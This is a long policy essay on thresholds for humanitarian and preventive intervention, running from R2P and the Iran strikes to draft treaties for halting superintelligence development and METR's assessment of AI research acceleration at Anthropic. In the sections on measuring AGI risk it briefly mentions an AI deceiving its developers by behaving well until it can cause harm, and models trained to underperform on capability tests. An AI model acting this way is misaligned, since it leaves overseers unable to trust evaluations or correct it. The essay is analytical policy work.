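A proposal published by the University of Texas's LBJ School would forbid humanitarian intervention that benefits rebels unless the state has targeted civilians. Bellamy thought R2P already gave similar protection. A crime against humanity must be widespread or systematic and form part of a policy, which leaves governments considerable room to fight rebels before the doctrine applies. A high threshold should discourage rebels who would merely take advantage of a rescue. It does less to deter rebels who want a massacre, since it only raises the number of their own people who must die before outsiders intervene.

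### Governments that stay below the line

A government can also plan its violence around the threshold. Kuperman observed that some states keep their response to a rebellion below the level they expect to trigger intervention and blame militias for any attacks on civilians. Others try to crush the rebellion before outsiders can react.

Serbia did both in Kosovo. In 1998 its forces killed about 700 people, a rate roughly a hundredth of that in Bosnia in 1992. To Kuperman, they seemed to be trying not to provoke NATO. That October President Slobodan Milosevic agreed to a ceasefire under threat of bombing, but the KLA used it to regroup and retake territory, and he resumed the campaign. When NATO later demanded terms that threatened his control of the province, he refused, and his forces began mass expulsions.

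The restraint of 1998 was partly a success, because several hundred deaths are far better than tens of thousands. But a government deterred from massacres by a threshold may also conclude that it can safely kill people more slowly. A single threshold for military action is especially easy to exploit if governments face no consequences below it. Sanctions and prosecutions at lower levels of violence would help.

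States can make this kind of calculation harder by keeping the criteria vague, since neither the rebels nor the government can then be sure what will bring in foreign troops. But vagueness also makes the criteria worse at their three functions, because a government can easily deny that a vague promise applies or claim that a vague permission does.

### Consent before the crisis

The precommitment regimes that Buchanan and Keohane proposed use clear rules but apply them only to states that have agreed to them. They would work as follows:

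1. An elected government signs a contract with a group of democratic states, the guarantors. It signs on behalf of its people, so the consent still counts if a coup removes the government.
2. The contract applies if violence breaks out that the government cannot control, either because it is too weak or because someone has overthrown it. The basic trigger is a massive violation of human rights on which the Security Council has failed to authorize action. A contract can add violent coups and revolutions, but a gradual slide into authoritarian rule does not count.
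3. The contract sets out which guarantors will intervene.
4. Before they do, states that doubt the need can question those in favour. Afterwards an independent body gets free access to the country and reports on the results and on whether the original case for action was credible.
5. A legitimate government can cancel the contract at any time, but people who have seized power cannot. The Security Council can also annul it with nine of its 15 votes, without a veto. The contract lapses if the protected government stops being democratic or threatens its neighbours.

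A new democracy might sign an agreement allowing intervention to deter its own army from a coup. A state with a history of ethnic violence might want protection against more of it. Others might want to choose who intervenes, so that a hostile neighbour has less excuse to invade in the name of rescue.

The design handles permission better than the Commission's tests do, because the state concerned has agreed to the intervention. It also has a stronger system of review. Its weak point is still commitment. Buchanan and Keohane admitted that guarantors might break their promise, and they wanted very clear triggers so that breaking it would do more damage to the guarantors' reputations. But plotters can also use clear triggers to see what to avoid. An elected leader who dismantles democracy slowly and without violence would not trigger the contract.

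The legal position is also uncertain. Some lawyers would argue that a state cannot consent to the use of force against itself. Buchanan and Keohane replied that the guarantors would be fighting only the people who had overthrown democracy. They also assumed that the vote to annul a contract would be procedural, but a permanent member that wanted to keep the contract in force might insist that the vote was substantive and veto the annulment.

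The political scientist Aidan Hehir made three objections in *A Response to "Precommitment Regimes for Intervention"* (2011), published by the journal Ethics & International Affairs:

- The scheme covers only democracies, whereas almost all the major humanitarian crises since the Cold War took place in other kinds of state, including Rwanda, Sudan, Yugoslavia and the Democratic Republic of Congo.
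- Similar arrangements already exist. Under Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, the organization may intervene in a member state to stop atrocities. Governments rarely use such powers because they lack the will, not because they lack permission.
- Somebody has to decide that the Security Council has failed. The Council may be right not to intervene, and it will nearly always say that it is being prudent, so a clash with the guarantors is likely.

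The first objection is decisive if the aim is to prevent another Rwanda, because a government planning genocide would not sign. It matters less for protecting new democracies from coups, which was the proposal's main purpose. The second is only partly right, because African Union members have accepted intervention by the organization as a whole, whereas a precommitment contract lets a state choose its guarantors and change its mind. But Hehir was right that more legal permission does little to make unwilling governments act. A contract could reduce the third problem by setting a deadline for the Council, though it would still have to specify who judges whether violence has reached the threshold.

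The idea is older than R2P. In 1945 and 1946 the states of the Americas debated a proposal by Uruguay's foreign minister, Eduardo Rodríguez Larreta. *The Promise of Precommitment in Democracy and Human Rights*, by Long and Friedman, reconstructs the proposal from archives in several countries. Each state would have committed itself to democracy and human rights at home, and the region would have acted as an insurer if a state broke that commitment. In return, the United States, as the region's great power, and neighbouring states would have promised to work through the regional system and not intervene on their own.

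The proposal won support from some states that faced threats to their democracy, but it failed. Its last element was unusual because it asked strong states to accept limits in exchange for the consent of weaker ones. Buchanan and Keohane's contracts include no such limits, since a guarantor promises to help under certain conditions but doesn't promise to stay out when those conditions are not met.

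## Proposals to extend the criteria to weapons and to AI

The Commission's six tests and Buchanan and Keohane's precommitment contracts both deal with violence inside a country. In 2004 several American scholars tried to apply similar reasoning to weapons of mass destruction (WMD), which are nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This is harder because a weapons programme can run for decades without hurting anyone, and its owner may never use the weapon. An attack on such a programme is therefore usually preventive, meaning the threat is not yet imminent, whereas pre-emptive force is used against an attack that is about to begin.

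### A duty to prevent

In *A Duty to Prevent* (2004), Lee Feinstein of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and Anne-Marie Slaughter, a dean at Princeton, proposed what they called a corollary to R2P. They argued that states have a collective duty to stop governments without "internal checks on their power" from acquiring or using weapons of mass destruction. They reasoned that the loss of life is just as senseless whether a ruler kills people over several years or in an instant.

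The duty applies to particular rulers as well as to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) sets the same rules for North Korea as for Norway, and Feinstein and Slaughter thought determined dictators had exploited this. Opponents and journalists can expose a dangerous programme in an open society, but in a closed one outsiders may find out too late. Recognizing the duty would shift the burden of proof, in their words, "from suspicious nations to suspected nations".

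Most of the measures they had in mind were peaceful or short of war, such as security guarantees, economic incentives, financial penalties, criminal charges against leaders and bans on taking part in civilian nuclear programmes. For the use of force, they kept versions of the Commission's tests of last resort, proportional means and reasonable prospects. They held that the Security Council should decide. If it was paralysed, states could turn to the regional organization most affected, then to another such as NATO, and only then to a coalition or to acting alone.

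However, they did not include an equivalent of the just cause threshold. They did not specify how far a weapons programme must have advanced, or how strong the evidence must be, before states may attack it.

Gareth Evans objected to this at a conference in April 2004, arguing that the rule of law is at risk when states judge governments by what they are rather than what they do (Evans 2004, *Uneasy Bedfellows*). He accepted that force might sometimes be justified before an attack is imminent, but the threat must at least be real, and the war in Iraq had just shown how badly governments can misjudge that. He proposed a sliding scale in which a state needs more multilateral support when the threat is less imminent or the evidence is weaker. He also feared that the Commission's principle would be "strangled at birth" if people came to associate it with preventive war.

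Evans was a little unfair about Iraq, where Feinstein and Slaughter preferred to send in large numbers of inspectors and try to prosecute Saddam Hussein rather than invade. But he was right about the missing threshold and the double standard. Feinstein and Slaughter applied their duty to Kim Jong Il's North Korea but not to China, even under Mao, because the duty had to be practical. The Commission had exempted the major powers for similar reasons, but only from military action. Evans preferred tougher rules for everyone, including limits on producing nuclear fuel and on withdrawing from the NPT.

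### Justification before the attack and review afterwards

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, put more trust in procedure. As Banta (2018), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, explains, they added a condition to the usual ones from just war theory: someone must be planning a wrongful act that would cause sudden and massive violations of human rights. A state that wanted to use preventive force would then go through these steps:

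1. It signs a contract with a diverse group of states that sets the terms on which it may act.
2. It presents its evidence to the Security Council and agrees in advance to an impartial review.
3. If the Council blocks the proposal, it can make its case to a coalition of democracies, which has its own procedures for holding states to account.
4. After the operation, the impartial body examines whether the earlier claims were accurate and whether the force was proportionate.
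5. States that were wrong face penalties, whether they had supported the action or opposed it.

The last step is unusual because a government that blocks action might have to help pay for reconstruction or supply peacekeepers if the danger turns out to be real. Most rules on force impose no such penalty. Buchanan and Keohane illustrated the danger of delay with Nazi Germany. Britain and France had better reason to see it as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but by 1939 it was much harder to stop.

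Buchanan and Keohane also proposed ways to stop powerful states from ignoring an unfavourable review. An intervening state could put money for compensation into escrow beforehand, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. The Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review and its penalties as procedural, so that no permanent member could veto them. A permanent member could dispute that classification, as it could for the vote to annul a precommitment contract. By 2011 Buchanan and Keohane themselves had become sceptical of the democratic coalition.

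The political scientist Michael Doyle developed a similar scheme with four standards: how lethal the threat is, how likely it is, whether force would meet the traditional just war conditions, and how far each side has respected the law. According to Banta, Doyle treated the standards as multiplicative, so a high score on one can make up for a lower score on another. This seems reasonable for ordinary weapons, but if the feared harm is human extinction, its size could make up for almost any weakness in the evidence.

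### Lee's critique

In *A Moral Critique of the Cosmopolitan Institutional Proposal* (2005), the philosopher Steven Lee argued that no procedure can justify what is otherwise unjustified. He wrote that anyone defending preventive force must show why a state is morally liable to attack when its aggression is only expected. He thought Buchanan and Keohane had not shown this.

A separate conference paper by Lee, *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, compares the problem with criminal law. Courts can punish people for conspiracy or attempted murder before anyone is hurt, but only if the accused have taken some step towards the crime. On this analogy, a state is liable to pre-emptive force once it has begun to launch an attack, but not when other states merely expect it to attack some day.

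Lee also thought preventive force would nearly always fail two of the traditional conditions. If the danger lies in the indefinite future, there is still time to negotiate, form alliances or strengthen deterrence, so force can't be a last resort. And because the danger comes from the intentions of a country's leaders, an effective attack will probably have to remove those leaders, which makes it hard to keep the war proportionate.

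Each preventive war makes the next one easier by setting a precedent, giving other aggressors a pretext and leaving rivals more afraid of surprise attack. Lee doubted that approval by an international body would solve this, because rules on force work best when they draw a bright line, and a conditional permission depends on judgements that are controversial and easily biased. He added in a note to his critique that the body Buchanan and Keohane wanted might one day become a real court, but that this possibility gave no legal justification to states that wanted to intervene now.

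In their reply, *Justifying Preventive Force* (2005), Buchanan and Keohane argued that preventive force could be justified if states decided on it through an appropriate institutional process. According to Banta, they argued that accountability would help keep a war proportionate even if it toppled a government. Buchanan later addressed liability more directly, arguing that a state can wrong others by imposing a dire risk on them before it attacks. He also argued that an attack expected in the next moment and one expected later do not differ in principle, and that the longer interval only calls for special caution.

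Buchanan's answer is convincing if a government is secretly preparing a biological weapon that it has decided to use, but much less so if the government has only acquired the ability to build one. Lee's own comparison with conspiracy arguably allows for the first case, because building the weapon is a step towards the crime. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about what counts as a first step.

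Banta's objection was more practical. He asked how much of the postwar harm in Iraq such a scheme would have prevented if it had been in place for the 2003 invasion. He concluded that such institutions were dangerously unlikely to produce proportionate wars. But nobody has built them, so their defenders can always reply that the institutions would change how governments behave.

### The strikes on Iran

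On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities and military targets. Nine days later American aircraft struck nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Neither government had asked the Security Council for authorization, so the strikes followed none of these schemes. They still illustrate the questions the schemes would have raised, some of which are hard to answer.

The cause was disputed. Iran had enriched uranium far beyond what power stations need. The day before Israel attacked, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its obligations. But American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. That assessment might not have mattered under the duty to prevent, because Feinstein and Slaughter had named Iran as a state that sponsored terrorism, repressed democracy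 and had clear nuclear ambitions. Buchanan and Keohane would have required evidence of a planned wrongful act. Lee would have asked whether Iran had begun an attack, and there was no public evidence that it had.

It was also doubtful that the bombing was a last resort. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman on 15 June, two days after it started. The two sides were far apart on enrichment, and Israel could argue that Iran was using the talks to gain time, but it is hard to show that a negotiation is futile when the next round is already scheduled.

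The American strikes were narrow and caused no known deaths, though Israel's wider campaign killed hundreds of people. The prospects of success for the American strikes are harder to assess. American officials claimed to have set the programme back about two years, while the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated a few months in a leaked assessment. On 28 February 2026, after new negotiations that month, the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. They called this pre-emptive self-defence and again cited the nuclear programme among their reasons. Within nine months, the limited strikes had led to something much closer to the regime change Lee expected from preventive force. The war was still unresolved in early December.

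The strikes also made it harder to find out what Iran was doing. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since June 2025, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026), published on 19 November. The week before, the IAEA admitted that it did not know the exact location of an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack as long as the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

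Any scheme that relies on a review after an attack faces a serious problem, because the bombed government holds much of the evidence and has every reason to keep reviewers out. The contracts and escrow that Buchanan and Keohane worked out are meant to make the intervening states cooperate. After the invasion of Iraq, American teams could search the whole country for weapons because the army had occupied it. Air strikes are usually less destructive than an invasion, but they leave the evidence under the target's control.

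### A draft treaty on superintelligence

Researchers have since drafted similar rules for AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wrote the fullest text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want governments to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond humans across cognitive tasks. They argue that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that no government would accept such a risk from anything else. They also want development to stop before AGI that could automate AI research, because such AGI might lead quickly to ASI.

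The treaty would limit training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |
| More than 10^22 FLOP, up to those limits | Developers report the run beforehand, use only approved techniques and need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
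| Less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. The treaty would require owners of any larger cluster to keep it in a declared and monitored facility, so that nobody could secretly complete a prohibited run within a practical time.

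The upper limit is low by the standards of 2025. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low as a safety margin, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be matched with 10^24 FLOP a little over four years from now. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

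These numbers largely serve as a just cause threshold, for which the Commission gave no figure. Scher and colleagues would prefer to regulate what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computation as a proxy. Under their definitions, anyone who breaks the limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Governments would therefore not have to prove what a developer intended, which was also the purpose of Feinstein and Slaughter's shift in the burden of proof. But the presumption would also cover a project no more dangerous than models that people already use every day, and it is unclear whether any measure could identify the dangerous projects.

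### Inspections and deadlines

An Executive Council would run the treaty and decide by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, but it could add others later. If there was credible information about a suspicious site, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, allows ten days for an explanation.

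These deadlines are strict, but the consensus rule means that either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory, much as any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto a resolution. Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence and receive all of the technical body's information. Other countries would not have this protection.

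### Article XII and the six tests

Article XII covers "Protective Actions", which range from sabotage and seizing chips to military force. Any member could take them against a state or other actor that is developing ASI in breach of the treaty's rules, whether or not that state has joined. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, though that reading is contestable. Similar agreements often leave the conditions for such actions implicit, but they spelled them out because they consider deterrence essential to the treaty and thought clear rules might prevent abuse.

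| The Commission's test | Article XII |
|---|---|
| Just cause | Credible evidence that someone is carrying out, or imminently intends, activities aimed at ASI that break the treaty's rules |
| Right intention | Only to prevent ASI; no regime change, seizure of resources or permanent occupation |
| Last resort | Sanctions, visa bans, an appeal to the Security Council or similar steps come first, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations |
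| Proportional means | Necessary and proportionate action, with harm to civilians kept down "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements" |
| Reasonable prospects | No explicit test |
| Right authority | Each member decides for itself, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards |

The just cause test has changed the most. The Commission required that people be dying or about to die. Under Article XII, it is enough that someone is carrying out a forbidden activity, so "imminent" refers to the activity and not to the catastrophe. Lee's comparison with conspiracy doesn't fit well either, because a developer who starts a huge training run may sincerely believe that the result will be safe and beneficial. Reckless endangerment, such as driving drunk through a crowded street, is a closer comparison, since police can stop a drunk driver who doesn't want to hurt anyone. The comparison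 is still imperfect because, with drunk driving, police can measure blood alcohol and decades of accidents show the danger.

Article XII deals with intention better than the Commission's report does. It requires a state that acts to publish a statement explaining its purpose, the activities and equipment it is targeting, and the conditions under which it will stop. The governments that intervened in Libya never had to do that. The weakness of the article is that the acting state may itself decide when the threat has ended, and could keep finding that it hasn't.

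The exception to last resort could be very broad. Scher and colleagues believe that ASI could arrive quickly and with little warning, so a government that shares this view could call almost any serious case time-sensitive.

The missing test of prospects matters most for major powers, and the countries most able to build ASI are nuclear powers. The wording rules out some futile attacks, since an action that can't work is arguably not "necessary". But it doesn't clearly require a government to consider whether an attack would start a larger war, which was the Commission's main worry.

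Article XII most resembles Buchanan and Keohane's scheme in its review after the action, but it lacks their main safeguards. The Executive Council's own members would conduct the review instead of an impartial body, and nobody would put compensation into escrow. If the consensus rule applies to findings, the Council could not condemn an action by the United States or China without that country's agreement. The other members promise not to retaliate against actions that meet the article's requirements.

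For members, the treaty works somewhat like a precommitment contract but is much harder to leave. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice, hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and remain subject to Article XII afterwards. States that never joined would face Protective Actions without having consented.

Scher and colleagues cite the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for Article XII, along with sanctions, earlier sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. They caution that precedents show that a measure is possible but not that it will be effective. The aftermath in Iran supports this caution. Protective Actions are supposed to end when the treaty's members certify that the dangerous activity has stopped, but after the strikes inspectors could no longer get into the sites they would have had to check.

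The drafters acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet and suggest that governments start with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Deterrence in place of legitimacy

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took a different approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argued that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive lead through AI, because the rival might then dominate it or lose control of the technology. The threatened power would sabotage the rival's project before that happened, covertly or, if that failed, by open attack. Since every government could foresee this, none would have much to gain from racing ahead. They called the situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine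 of mutual assured destruction, and thought it already described relations between the leading AI powers.

MAIM requires only that rivals believe sabotage will happen, not that they agree on when it is legitimate. This avoids the hardest part of negotiating a treaty, but it also removes most of what the Commission was trying to achieve. A government would act because it feared losing power, so it might sabotage a careful project that was ahead and ignore a reckless one that was behind, and it would not have to show anyone evidence before or after acting.

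Hendrycks and his co-authors did want some understandings between rivals, such as a clear ladder of escalation and data centres located away from cities. These would make conflict less dangerous but would not settle who is entitled to act.

Critics have mostly questioned whether the deterrence would work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation challenged the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation comes only after it, whereas MAIM requires a government to strike first, on its own estimate of how close a rival is to a decisive lead. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued that this creates an observability problem, because governments might miss a real breakthrough, or launch an attack over one that never happened. David Abecassis, who later helped draft the MIRI treaty, thought deterrence would need red lines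 that rivals could see well before the point of danger.

Under MAIM, a government that waits may lose its only chance to act, so uncertainty pushes it towards attacking. A defender could point out that nuclear deterrence survived false alarms and vague red lines, but during the Cold War the safest response to an ambiguous signal was usually to wait, because each side could still retaliate if the attack was real.

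### Risk limits and declared thresholds

Other proposals do not involve force. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten set out in March 2025, would require strict oversight of training above a certain amount of computation. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise audits and could order a pause if the risk became unacceptable. With a numerical limit on that risk, governments would have to agree beforehand on how much danger they will tolerate. The MIRI treaty leaves that judgement to its drafters. Governments would still have to agree on an estimate of the risk, and the probability of losing control of an AI is much harder to measure than computation.

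Individual governments could also declare, without a treaty, what would lead them to intervene against an AI project. This would be quicker than negotiating, give developers some warning, and make deterrence less dependent on guesswork. But a rival can learn from a declared threshold how far it can safely go, as happened in Kosovo in 1998. Other states would also not have agreed to the threshold, so they would have little reason to regard an attack as legitimate just because the attacker had announced its conditions first.

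## When an AGI project would be dangerous enough, and how anyone would know

Whether governments rely on a treaty or on declared red lines, they need an equivalent of the just cause threshold before they coerce an AI developer. The Commission required large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing that was under way or clearly likely. The nearest equivalent for AGI is a serious chance that a project will produce an AI that its developers can't control, or one that helps somebody kill people on a comparable scale. Human extinction would be grave enough, but people disagree about how likely it is and which projects make it more likely.

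Atrocities leave bodies, witnesses and burned villages, and earlier massacres show investigators what to look for. No AI project has caused a comparable catastrophe, so nobody has learned what usually comes before one. A data centre looks the same in satellite images whether the model inside it is harmless or dangerous. There may also be no smaller disaster to warn people, because an AI that can deceive its developers could behave well until it was able to do serious harm.

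### What experts think the risk is

Estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 50 or more. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, gave a median chance of about 0.4 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI specialists gave 3 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, the median chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was 5 per cent. Scher and colleagues point out that 38 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or higher, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. They also cite Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, who gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe in 2023, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has given 10 to 25 per cent.

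Some experts had become much more alarmed by November 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares much of this alarm, acknowledged that many others were sceptical.

These numbers can't simply be averaged, because they cover different events and periods. They also describe AI in general, whereas a just cause test must be applied to one project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the risk of disaster isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. This view suits his interests as the head of an AI company, but it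 is probably right. Two projects of the same size could carry very different risks, so a government can learn little from a survey average about the project it suspects.

### What "reckless" could mean

The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, defines recklessness as consciously disregarding "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Under this definition, an AI developer is reckless only if its project is dangerous, it knows about the danger, and it fails to take reasonable precautions. Governments could look for signs of this in at least five ways.

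| Measure | What it shows | How a developer could evade it | How quickly it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The size of a training run, and very roughly how capable the model will be | Divide the run between sites, train on a stronger model's outputs, or pass training off as ordinary use of a model | Within a year or two, as algorithms improve |
| Measured capabilities | What a model can do on tests | Keep the best model secret, test it without good tools, or train it to underperform | Within months, as models outgrow the tests |
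| AI doing AI research | How much AI is speeding up work on its own successors | Hide internal records, or credit the progress to extra staff and chips | Slowly, though people can dispute the baseline |
| Missing safeguards | Whether the developer takes known precautions | Adopt them on paper and neglect them in practice | With each large gain in capability |
| Refusal of inspection | Whether outsiders can check anything | Admit inspectors but restrict what they see | Hardly at all |

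A big advantage of using training compute as a threshold is that outsiders can look for it before a run is finished. Large runs need thousands of expensive, specialized chips, which governments can trace through suppliers, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers. But there is no agreement on where to set the threshold. The MIRI draft treaty would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models above 10^26. A threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred is tolerable in the two laws, where crossing it means extra paperwork, but not if crossing it could lead to an air strike.

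Tests of what a model can do measure the danger more directly, but they can be run only after at least part of the training, and models soon become too capable for them to measure precisely. METR, a non-profit in California that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the leading model managed tasks of about five hours in January 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A model released two and a half months after the previous leader then scored about 12 hours. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model was near the limit of what the test could measure. If a treaty had set its limit at 24 hours, this result could not have shown whether the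 model exceeded it.

Tests of public models can also miss the most advanced ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. That argument did not hold once the company's internal models were included.

AI's contribution to AI research may be the most relevant measure, because it could lead to the runaway progress that people fear most. It is also the hardest to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025, but code is only one part of research. Kwa, a METR researcher, used the company's code figures to model researchers' productivity, and noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with the assumptions.

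A large increase in productivity can produce a much smaller increase in progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked through the arithmetic:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.
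2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner at the faster pace, which pushes the requirement up to perhaps ten times.

Cotra called the result very uncertain, but it roughly matches Anthropic employees' informal reports that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Those reports are weak evidence, however. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

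A project can be dangerous by any of these three measures and still be careful. Weak security against theft, no monitoring of AI agents and no way to stop a run are more direct signs of recklessness. But the industry has no fixed standard for safeguards. Anthropic once promised to stop training at a certain capability threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with more flexible responses, partly because it saw little sense in unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. If none of the leading companies takes a precaution, its absence doesn't distinguish a reckless project from an ordinary one.

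A refusal to allow inspections is much easier to establish, and it doesn't depend on the state of the technology. But governments and companies also refuse inspections to protect military or trade secrets. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and many governments inferred that he was hiding weapons. He turned out to have none, and American investigators later concluded that he had wanted Iran to think he might have some.

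No single measure is good enough, so a workable definition of recklessness would have to combine several. A project could count as reckless if it could plausibly produce an AI able to automate AI research, its developer has received a formal warning about the danger, and the developer either lacks safeguards that comparable projects use or won't let anyone check them. The warning removes the need to guess what the developer knew. Scher and colleagues would find this definition too lenient, because they believe that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe and that even the most careful project to build it is therefore reckless. Governments would have to settle that disagreement before they could agree on any list of safeguards.

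### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published an unusually thorough attempt to establish such facts from inside a company. Anthropic had invited METR to examine whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on computing power, staffing, test results and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

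METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR had confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. But METR warned that the acceleration might not extend from well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, to messier work.

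Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that it was removing information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is reasonable, and atrocity investigators rarely face it. The UN inquiry on Darfur could publish its findings without helping anyone commit a massacre, whereas a full account of how a company doubled its rate of progress could help a more careless company do the same.

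Publishing everything would not have settled the matter either. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to weigh it.

The investigation did show how much a public report can leave out. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) described a less certain private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and listed a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. A foreign government that relied on the public report would not have known how close the company was to its own threshold.

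Governments would be seriously mistaken to treat crossing such a threshold as proof of danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had crossed the threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Crossing the threshold is an early warning that might justify an inspection, but it falls well short of just cause.

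METR comes close to the impartial fact-finder that the Commission hoped for and could not find. But METR gained access because Anthropic invited it, and a reckless developer would have no reason to invite it. If a METR report could lead to sabotage or an air strike, even careful companies might stop inviting its staff, much as the Red Cross feared losing its own access. Compulsory inspections would avoid the need for an invitation, but only in countries whose governments accept them.

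### A threshold met by expectation

The threshold appears in Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version dates from July. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that to meet the threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year. Automation of research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic clarified the definition in April, after readers pointed out problems with the wording.

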